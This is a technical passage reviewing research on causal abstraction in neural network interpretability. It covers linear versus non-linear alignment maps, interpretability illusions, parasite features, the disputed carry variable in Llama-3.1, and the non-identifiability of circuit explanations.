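Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn nothing about a network from causal abstraction unless they also assume something about how networks encode information. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables if they allow only rotations, but they will find variables everywhere if they allow any map.

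For example, DAS found only a partial match for a carry in Llama-3.1. A more flexible map might raise the IIA to 100%, but if that map can add, nobody could tell whether the network or the map had computed the carry. Researchers already face this question because the methods entered in the BlackboxNLP competition used non-linear projections.

Geiger and colleagues reply that implementation is always relative to a class of maps. Their account, *abstraction under translation*, requires the algorithm to be a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network, and researchers have to say which translations they permit. On this account, the claim "the network computes a carry" is incomplete unless it specifies a class of translations, such as rotations.

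Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no restriction on the class of maps, nearly every network implements every algorithm that solves its task, but they don't think this makes the concept useless. With any such map, a researcher can intervene on one variable of the algorithm while leaving the others alone, and can predict the network's resulting output. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as a way to control a network, at least in principle. The method is demanding, because whoever builds the map must already know the algorithm's output for every swap.

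One could instead require the map to be natural in some deeper sense, or use an independent theory of what internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues note that either approach would need support from outside their theory of causal explanation. That theory requires an explanation only to show what would happen if things were different, and even the strangest map does that.

In their view, the strange maps lack explanatory value. The existing theory would be about all we need if we wanted to understand only one fixed network on a fixed list of inputs. But tasks such as summarizing a text have no complete list of inputs, and we usually see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs. We may also want to predict the effects of further training.

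Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can predict what happens when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A child who can tell the arrows apart only has to feed them into the existing comparison. The circuit that computes its answer in one step from all four inputs has no separate comparison of the second pair to reuse.

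Geiger and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on changed versions of a task, such as the price-range question with prices in Turkish lira. A lookup table has no entry for lira, so such predictions are possible only if the map picks out something that the network itself uses on new inputs.

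This reply means accepting that no single class of maps is correct for all purposes. Geiger and colleagues expect the best restriction to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Someone who thinks that a network either computes a carry or does not will find this unsatisfying. But a claim relative to a class of maps is still objective. Once researchers have named the class, whether any map in it works is a fact about the network, and predictions about new inputs can be wrong.

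### Do networks store variables linearly?

The case for allowing only rotations depends on the linear representation hypothesis. One argument for the hypothesis is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, which makes a variable easy to extract if it lies along a few fixed directions. Neuroscientists use the same rule of thumb when they fit linear models to brain recordings. However, networks also apply non-linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why these could not extract a variable encoded in a more complicated way.

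The second argument is that looking for linear variables has worked. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found them for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and board games, among other things. But these studies assumed that the variables would be linear, so they show that many are, but not how many nonlinear ones they missed.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Csordás and colleagues trained some of them to repeat sequences and found what they call onion representations. The direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and its size stores the position. In an invented version with sizes of 100, 10 and 1, the sequence "a, b, a" would give

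h = 100u_a + 10u_b + 1u_a = 101u_a + 10u_b,

where u_a and u_b are the directions for the two symbols. The first and third symbols now lie on the same line, so no rotation can put them in separate coordinates. A non-linear map can, by reading the digits of 101.

Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models store weekdays on a circle and numbers on a helix. This refutes the idea that every variable has a single direction, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 adds on several circles, and they located the totals with DAS, a linear method. Sutter and colleagues also report that a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure better than a linear one, but a probe shows only what information is present, not whether the network uses it. A GPT model trained on the board game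 Othello seemed to store the board non-linearly until other researchers found a linear description of it.

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites more recent studies as growing evidence that models use representations too complex for the hypothesis. It recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, but finds that they increase the risk of spurious matches. On this evidence, rotations are a reasonable place to start, but a failed search with rotations doesn't show that a network lacks the variable.

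### What each restriction rules out

Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from performing comparisons like the one in the small circuit. This restriction also distinguished the two logical formulas when Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. False matches are still possible, however. *Parasite Features* shows that some linear maps can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features, and several algorithms may fit the same network even when the maps are linear.

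A restriction on complexity would be less rigid. Researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA, or plot how IIA rises as the map becomes more flexible. The Pythia results suggest that such curves are informative, because the required complexity fell as the model learned. But researchers would still have to decide whether a rotation with an IIA of 90% is better evidence than a two-layer map with 100%. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes, and proposed limits on memorization and measures of a probe's description length, but never reached agreement.

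One could also limit how much a map magnifies small differences. The theorem relies on maps that can treat any difference between two hidden states, even one of 0.0006, as a reliable signal. A limit on magnification, combined with some tolerance for noise, would exclude many of these maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines a network's representations using linear maps that never make a vector longer.

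Success on unseen inputs is a weak requirement if those inputs are of the same kind as the training inputs. The score of over 80% in random pair-comparison networks came from such inputs. The test with new names was more demanding, and it did separate the trained language model from the random one. Researchers therefore need to change something that the map could have memorized, and to decide what to change before they see the results. The map for the small circuit follows a simple rule and works on all 16 possible inputs, so even this kind of test cannot rule it out, and only a limit on the map itself can.

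A comparison with random networks shows how much of an IIA the map could have produced by itself. If a map scores 100% on both a trained network and a random one, its score on the trained network is no evidence for the variable, though the network may still have it. Random networks are also an imperfect baseline. The small Pythia models scored lower after training than before, so random hidden states may be easier for a flexible map to fit. Testing a rival algorithm on the same trained network, as in the experiment with the two formulas, avoids this problem.

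*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards that it says reduce the problem without removing it: each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, tests penalize maps that ignore real causal influences, and researchers intervene on several variables at once. But the theorem's map already uses a separate coordinate for each variable and passes tests that change several of them. Separate groups restrict the choice of map only if they consist of the network's own neurons or of coordinates from a limited class of maps.

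The most convincing evidence would therefore combine several of these tests. A map from a limited class should work on a new kind of input without further training, while maps from the same class should fail on a random network and on rival algorithms.

### When a simpler algorithm explains errors better

Researchers also have to choose how complicated an algorithm to accept. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly unless both units digits are 5, when it drops the carry and answers 50 for 25 + 35. The ordinary carry rule agrees with the network on 99 of the 100 pairs of units digits. The rule "carry if the digits add up to ten or more, unless both are 5" agrees on all 100, so only this more complicated rule satisfies the exact equation for abstraction.

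Only the ordinary rule lets us say that the network misrepresents the carry in 25 + 35. The interventions can't distinguish between the two rules, because both predict that setting the carry to 1 will change 50 to 60.

Geiger and colleagues prefer the ordinary rule because it predicts better and because the larger system tends to correct the exceptions. Both reasons can be tested. If the network gets 25 + 35 right when the numbers are written as words, or after a little more training, the ordinary rule was the better guide. If it fails to carry when adding two fives in every format and every column, the odd rule has predicted errors that the ordinary rule did not.

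An algorithm can be useful even if it doesn't fully match the model. In Feucht and colleagues' study of month questions, the algorithm always gives the right answer, but the model sometimes makes mistakes. The algorithm still helped the researchers trace many of those mistakes to a single step, converting the total to a month.

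## Interventions that create effects the network does not normally produce

A swap can change a network's answer exactly as an algorithm predicts, but through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it has none, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, but later layers do use it and would leave out the carry if it were −1. The network gets the carry from somewhere else.

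With (1, 0) as the base state and (−1, 0) as the source state, we can try four swaps:

| What we swap | State after the swap | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | no |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | no |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | no |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | yes |

A swap along the diagonal moves the base by the distance between the two states in that direction, which is 1.41, so each coordinate drops by 1. The base and source differ only in the coordinate that no layer reads, but the swap also changes the coordinate that normally never varies, and only that change affects the answer. DAS searches for directions that change the answer as predicted, so it would choose the diagonal.

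### An illusion in GPT-2 Small

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call a direction *causally disconnected* if it separates the inputs but has no effect, and *dormant* if it could change the output but doesn't vary. They expect both to be common in transformers because of the feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward network turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into 3,072 activations and then back into 768 numbers. The matrix for the last step therefore maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero.

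Makelov and colleagues tested this on the sentences about Mary and John at the store. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, which heads in later layers use to pick the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position, once in the feed-forward network's 3,072 activations and once in the hidden state after layer 8. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

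In the table, "preference removed" is the average drop in the model's preference for the right name, as a share of the original preference. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. "Answers changed" is the share of swaps after which the model chose the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations of the feed-forward network | −8% | 0.0% |
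| The DAS direction in these activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in this hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part of it that these heads ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

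Swapping activations only along the direction in the feed-forward network removes almost half of the preference, while swapping all 3,072 activations removes none. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminates most of the effect, although that part has no effect by itself. The two-coordinate example follows the same pattern.

The direction in the hidden state, by contrast, works almost as well without the part that the later heads ignore. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the names. Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the position. They recommend running DAS on hidden states because all information that reaches later layers at that token position must pass through them.

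Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that the feed-forward network really does represent the position, in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel out. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), would raise the second coordinate by 1 instead of lowering it. Swapping both diagonals together changes nothing, just as swapping the whole feed-forward activation barely affects the names. Makelov and colleagues doubt this explanation partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything that network learned. They also argue that almost any feed-forward network between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it will contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all these networks took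 part in the task.

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Swapping along one direction made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or swapped all of the feed-forward network's activations instead. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to a feed-forward network's output matrix, works even in layers that other researchers had found do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also depends on the ignored part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

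### Is it an illusion to use ignored directions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how representations are arranged, and argue that a faithful representation can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Their main example is a network that Makelov and colleagues invented to illustrate the illusion. It copies a number x using three hidden neurons:

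h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Everyone agrees that h₃ carries x. The questionable direction combines h₁, which has no effect on the output, with h₂, which does not vary across inputs. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping along either h₃ or the questionable direction changes the output to 5.

To test for an illusion, one keeps only the part of a direction that affects the output and checks whether the swap still works. Here the output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃'s direction along this vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap with it gives only 1.8. By this test, h₃ would be an illusion, even though it is the neuron that actually carries the number.

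Their calculation leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but here it removes it:

| Direction | State after the full swap | Output | Output with only the part that is read | The same after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

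Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, h₃ by a wider margin. The test does not distinguish them in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable, though not quite for the reason they give.

Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that the labels in this small network are artificial. If we describe its hidden layer in rotated coordinates, the suspicious direction can take over the role of h₃. Doing the same in GPT-2 would mean mixing the activations of the feed-forward network with those of other components. They think this would give a worse explanation, because attention heads and feed-forward networks seem to do different jobs.

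Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. They consider an IIA of 4.2% in the feed-forward network a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got about 4% there and 70% in the hidden state. They object to measuring how much of the preference a swap removes, because this can be large when nothing important happens. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measured drop in preference is about 50%.

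That example is unusual for this task, though. GPT-2 Small typically favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. The swap therefore weakens the preference but rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with this effect would be enough to change it.

The experiment with facts has a more serious weakness, because each direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other pair.

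Both sides agree that the feed-forward network in layer 8 does not supply the name's position. In Wu and colleagues' search, IIA was 11% for the state entering the layer, 48% for the output of its attention heads and 69% for the state leaving it, while the outputs of feed-forward networks stayed at about 0% in every layer. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can get its information from one direction and its effect from another, so the effect alone doesn't show that the network connects the two. But an intervention isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it overlaps with directions the network ignores, as Wu and colleagues show. Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the misleading direction in the name experiment.

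### Hidden states that no input produces

In the network that copies a number, swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces, because h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input. This is a counterexample to another claim by Wu and colleagues, that interchange interventions stay, by construction, among the states that inputs can produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to swap values between a network's states without creating states it does not normally produce. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that, for nearly every shape, enough swaps will produce a state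 outside it. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because any combination of coordinate values from points inside the box is also inside it.

Grant and colleagues tested three methods used on real models: moving a state along the average difference between two groups, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and Boundless DAS. For each, they compared natural states with states after the intervention using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their results wrong.

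Whether such a divergence matters depends on what the later layers do with it. If ψ stands for the later layers and X for a set of states, a change v is harmless to the output when

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

The state (1, 0, 5) passes this test because nothing uses h₁, so the output is the same as for (5, 0, 5). Later layers might also depend only on the sign of a coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 0.5 to 3 would then make no difference, even if no input takes it above 1.

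Whether a divergence is harmful can depend on the claim being tested. Suppose an intervention causes a change in layer 12 that layer 15 cancels out. The change doesn't matter for a claim about the final answer, but it could mislead a researcher who wants to know how layer 12 works.

Grant and colleagues describe two kinds of harm and built small networks to demonstrate both. In the first, the unnatural state activates a hidden pathway that produces the predicted answer, as in the two-coordinate example, so the experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis. In the second, the unnatural state changes the network's behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't detect. For instance, a swap aimed at the carry might give the right answer on every bare sum but disrupt the model when the same sum appears in a longer text.

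Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps the states after an intervention close to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A second version applies only to the directions that matter for the variable, and it made swaps more accurate on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues call this an initial step. In the two-coordinate example, the extra term would discourage the diagonal, since (0, −1) is far from both natural states. It would help less if the second coordinate sometimes reached −1 on other inputs for an unrelated reason.

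### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* deals with this harder case. An imaginary English language model uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. We add one neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and connect its output to nothing, so the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. But we can now intervene along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's own direction for singular and plural verbs. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence with the subject "woman" into one with the subject "man" changes "is" to "are", which makes the model seem to choose its verbs by gender.

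The *discriminative direction* separates the inputs, and the *steering direction* changes the output. A parasite feature links the two, although the network does not. Unlike in the illusion of Makelov and colleagues, the steering direction can be in regular use, and the discriminative direction can matter for other tasks. For example, a real model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she". The hidden state after the swap may therefore look natural, but for a different input.

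The paper proves that an invertible linear map can create such a link under three assumptions:

1. There is a steering direction with a threshold t. The output shows one behaviour whenever a state's value along this direction is above t, and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below −t.
2. There is a discriminative direction with a threshold d. States have values above d if the input has the feature and below −d if it does not.
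3. The two directions are not parallel, and the groups of states are compact enough that g/s > (m + t)/(2d). Here g is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, s is the widest spread within one group along the discriminative direction, and m is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction.

The proof relies on the fact that a linear map can read from one direction and write to another. Swapping one of its coordinates changes the base state to

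h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b))w,

where r is the direction it reads and w is the vector it writes. For a rotation, r and w are always the same. For other linear maps they can differ, and w can be as long as necessary.

Suppose the gender values are between 1 and 1.2 for feminine subjects and between −1.2 and −1 for masculine ones. The steering values are between −0.5 and 0.5, with a threshold of 3, and the two directions are perpendicular. Then g/s is 2.5/0.2 = 12.5 and the right-hand side is 3.5/2 = 1.75, so the third assumption holds. A map can move the state two units along the steering direction for every unit of difference in gender value between the source and the base. Swapping a feminine source into a masculine base then raises the steering value by at least 4, which takes it past 3 from any starting point. Swapping between two feminine subjects changes it by at most 0.4, which leaves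 it below 3.

The proof also requires a condition missing from the list, that the network already gives the algorithm's answers without a swap. When base and source are the same input, h′ equals h_b whatever the map is, so a map cannot correct a wrong answer. A model that adds correctly meets this condition for the carry. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the example with gender and verbs, because the model writes "the woman is" where the algorithm requires "are", though a map can still make differences in gender control the verb.

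### What is proved for rotations

A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a difference. In the two-coordinate example, the states differ by 2 in the first coordinate, but the diagonal swap changes the second by only 1. With the gender values above, a rotation could not move the steering value past 3.

*Parasite Features* includes a separate theorem for rotations, with stricter assumptions. The threshold d must be larger than m + t, so the gender values in the example would have to be more than 3.5 from zero, rather than more than 1. The states within each group must also not vary too much along either direction. The printed proof uses the difference between the discriminative and steering directions, which would push the output the wrong way under the paper's definitions, but using their sum fixes this.

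The researchers experimented with maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. These maps rotate the hidden state, stretch or shrink two of the new coordinates along a pair of perpendicular axes, and then swap one coordinate. Stretching provides the amplification that rotations lack, and limiting it to two coordinates let the researchers plot the result.

They tested the link between gender and verbs on Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, using prompts like "The man next to the counter", always with a singular subject. They trained each map on 400 pairs so that swapping in the other gender changed the preferred verb form and swapping in the same gender did not. On new pairs, the maps with stretching gave strong control over the verb in many layers, and rotations gave weaker but still noticeable control.

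In the best layer of GPT2-Medium, rotations multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 13, compared with 12 for the maps with stretching. In Qwen2-1.5b, rotations multiplied the odds by about 8 and the maps with stretching by about 17. The researchers leave open why GPT2-Medium differs, but they mention the possibility that rotations find parasite features there too.

A third task used reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A model should judge the sentiment by the adjectives. The researchers trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B to make the judgement depend on the topic instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On new words, swapping the topic made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other. The control swaps, which stayed within a topic, also shifted the judgement, although they should have left it unchanged.

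### The disputed carry in Llama 3.1

A parasite feature of this kind does little harm, because nobody would propose that a language model's verbs depend on the subject's gender. A carry is more dangerous because it is a plausible part of addition. Rotations had given only a partial match for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, so a more flexible map might have settled whether the model uses one.

*Parasite Features* reports that the maps with stretching do reach a high score. In layer 20, swapping the supposed carry gave the predicted answer on more than 96% of new pairs. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the model uses a carry.

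The researchers give three reasons to doubt that the model uses a carry. The first comes from a control task, in which they trained the same kind of map to change the answer by a number n other than 10 whenever base and source differed in their carry. With n = 3, a swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88 instead of 81. No sensible method of addition has a variable that does this, but the maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of pairs for every n from 1 to 9. A similar score for n = 10 is therefore no evidence that the model uses a carry.

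The second reason is geometric. The researchers moved the states of randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane formed by the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Natural states formed two groups, one with a carry and one without, but both were in a region where the answer didn't change. To raise or lower the answer by ten, the researchers had to move a state at right angles to the line between the groups. Because the prompts were random, the region where answers rise by ten should also include sums that already have a carry, and setting the carry to 1 could not raise those answers.

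The third reason is an ablation. When the researchers removed the whole plane from the hidden state, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums hardly changed:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Removing the plane that supposedly holds the carry | 98.8% |
| Removing a random plane, average of ten trials | 99.12% (± 0.13) |

The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, but much smaller than it would be if the model relied on this plane for the carry. A model that always left out the carry would get nearly half of random sums wrong. The researchers do not treat the ablation as proof, because a backup component could have supplied the carry.

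Experiments by Feucht and colleagues on the same model suggest that the plane might act on a total the model has already computed. In questions about months, the model had finished computing the total by layer 18. If it also finishes ordinary sums by then, a direction that adds ten in layer 20 changes the total after the model has computed it, including any carry.

One can still argue that Llama represents a carry. We know from grammar that the model should keep gender and verbs separate, but a carry and an increase of ten belong together by definition, so we cannot call their link spurious just from what the directions mean. The paper gives conditions under which two directions count as independent but does not fully define independence. It also accepts that Llama might store a real carry non-linearly. The evidence shows that Llama probably doesn't keep a carry in this plane, and that the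 high score doesn't help decide whether the model has one.

### How to check a subspace

A researcher who has found a subspace with a high IIA can check its effects before trusting it by moving states to many points in the subspace, not just those that swaps produce, and plotting the output at each point together with the natural states. *Parasite Features* did this for the number of the subject, a variable that Pythia-1b should have. The states from singular and plural prompts were already in the regions that produce "is" and "are", and moving a state from one group to the other changed the verb. For the carry and for gender, the natural states were not in the regions that corresponded to their supposed values. Checking which region the natural states are in is safer than relying on angles in the plot, because a map that stretches coordinates can change the angles.

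Ablation can then test whether the network depends on the subspace, provided it removes the discriminative and steering directions together. In the two-coordinate example, removing only the diagonal from the state (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5). The dormant coordinate is no longer 0, so the answer may change, and the network will seem to depend on a direction it never uses. Removing both coordinates gives (0, 0), which does not change the answer. Ablating random subspaces of the same size shows how much damage to expect from any ablation.

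We can also compare the states after a swap with natural ones. The average distance between them is a useful first measure, but it doesn't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. Checking which directions have left their natural range, and whether later layers respond to them, is more informative. The comparison should include natural states from inputs that have the variable's new value. A parasite feature can produce a state that is common in the network overall but doesn't occur for those inputs, and only this narrower comparison would reveal that.

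A control task is often the easiest check to add. The researcher trains the same kind of map to find a variable that the network does not need for its task. The control should use the same layer, inputs and amount of training as the real test. The swaps that changed sums by three met these conditions. If the control scores about as well, the original score is weak evidence about what the network computes. A control that is easier or harder than the real test is less useful, because a difference in scores could then come from the difference in difficulty.

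## Several explanations for one network, and networks built with a known structure

Suppose a proposed carry passes every check: a rotation locates it, ablation shows that the network needs it, and control tasks fail. A different algorithm might still pass the same checks. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard.

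Unrestricted alignment maps can make almost any algorithm fit, and parasite features can produce false matches even with linear maps. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms directly to neurons instead of using either kind of map, in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

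The first way starts by locating circuits that compute XOR. They ran every possible part of the network by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then gave each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that had to be consistent with the gates of the neurons feeding into it. Often more than one gate fits. For example, a neuron that holds x₁ + x₂ has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an "or" gate if both 1 and 2 count as true, and an "and" gate if only 2 does. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 across all the circuits.

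The second way starts with an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues chose two algorithms for XOR and tried to match their variables to every group of neurons. Even after excluding redundant variants, 159 matches had an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. The usual test of causal abstraction therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or location.

They repeated the search on many networks trained to compute simple logic gates. The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the hidden layers:

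| Neurons per hidden layer | Interpreted circuits (median) | Matches with an IIA of 100% (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer spare neurons, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

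Nobody can count the explanations of a language model this way, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large transformers may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### Explanations that are true together

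Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition overstates the problem. In the invented network that stores a carry in both a and b, a search would count a, b and the pair as three circuits, but it is consistent to say that each is enough to produce the right answers.

Two different algorithms can also both be right. Here is another invented network for XOR:

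h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

g₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, g₂ = h₃

y = g₁ − g₂, where a value above 0.5 means yes.

One algorithm checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs yes if either condition is true. Its variables are in h₁ and h₂. Another checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs yes if the first condition is true and the second is false. Its variables are in g₁ and g₂. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100%, even when we replace their two variables with values from different source inputs.

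A stricter test would not rule out either algorithm, because both satisfy the full abstraction equation. They describe successive stages of one computation. If we start with a more detailed algorithm that has a variable for each of the five hidden neurons, dropping the second layer's variables gives the first algorithm, and dropping the first layer's variables gives the second algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will be enough to settle on a single one, since it is hard to see why an entirely different algorithm should be ruled out for using one extra neuron.

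Two explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention. The "either" and "both" algorithms for combining two copies of a carry conflict, and one swap is enough to reject "both". When no available intervention distinguishes two explanations, experiments can only identify the group they belong to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this group an equivalence class and treats working out its members as part of the analysis.

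Apparent conflicts can also come from differences in method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

So having several explanations for one network is harmless when they describe different parts or levels of the same computation, but it is a defect when they imply different results for an intervention that nobody has run, especially if the experiment's design excludes that intervention.

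### Two inputs that are always equal

For example, a network could have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons that copy them, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The output is y = h₁, so x₂ has no effect on it. But suppose the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose someone now claims that x₂ determines a hidden variable, which determines the output, and assigns this variable to h₁. On both permitted inputs, h₁ equals x₂. Copying the value of h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) changes the output to 1, as the claim predicts. The explanation satisfies the abstraction equation on every permitted input, although it names the wrong cause. The mistake shows only on an input such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 but the explanation predicts 0.

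If we accept the explanation only under the condition x₁ = x₂, we can still predict the output, but we can't say which input it depends on. The claim "x₂ causes the output" is about what would happen if x₂ changed and x₁ did not, which the condition rules out. One argument for accepting the condition anyway is that networks do learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs, and we may want to explain those too.

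Testing on all four inputs solves this puzzle, but no finite set of tests solves it in general. For any list of tested inputs, a second network could behave the same way on the list but differently on another input. Researchers therefore also have to assume something about the untested inputs, for instance that the network has no special rule for them.

In such a small network, we could also look at the connections and see that nothing leads from x₂ to h₁. We could use this fact when applying the stricter definition that Lorenz and Tull propose, which requires the algorithm's functions to correspond to parts of the network. In a language model, most inputs are connected to most later states, so the connections rule out much less.

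### An audit of fifty digit-reading networks

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic version of the puzzle. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink. If the first digit, the pointer, is small (0 to 4), it selects the second digit, and if it is large (5 to 9), it selects the third. The network must classify the selected digit as small or large. In ordinary images, large digits are always red and small digits always green, so a network can classify the digit by its shape or by its colour.

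Each network has one unit for each of three digits and normally computes its answer from these units, whose values are either 0 or 1. The auditor sees 5,000 ordinary images with the unit values and answers. This leaves four possibilities for each digit. Its unit may be 1 when the shape is that of a large digit, when the ink is red, when both are true, or when at least one is. For all three digits, that makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate algorithms.

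Swapping units between ordinary images would not distinguish the 64 candidates, because they all assign the same values to the units on those images and so predict the same results. The auditor has to break the link between shape and colour by changing a digit's ink or replacing it with a digit of the other size.

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 50 networks. The table shows how often the intended algorithm, which relies on shape, gave the wrong prediction when they changed one or two of these six properties.

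| Networks | Number | Accuracy on ordinary images | Edits mispredicted by the intended algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ink that always matched size | 5 | 100% | 52% |
| Trained with ink that matched 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Trained with ink that matched 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
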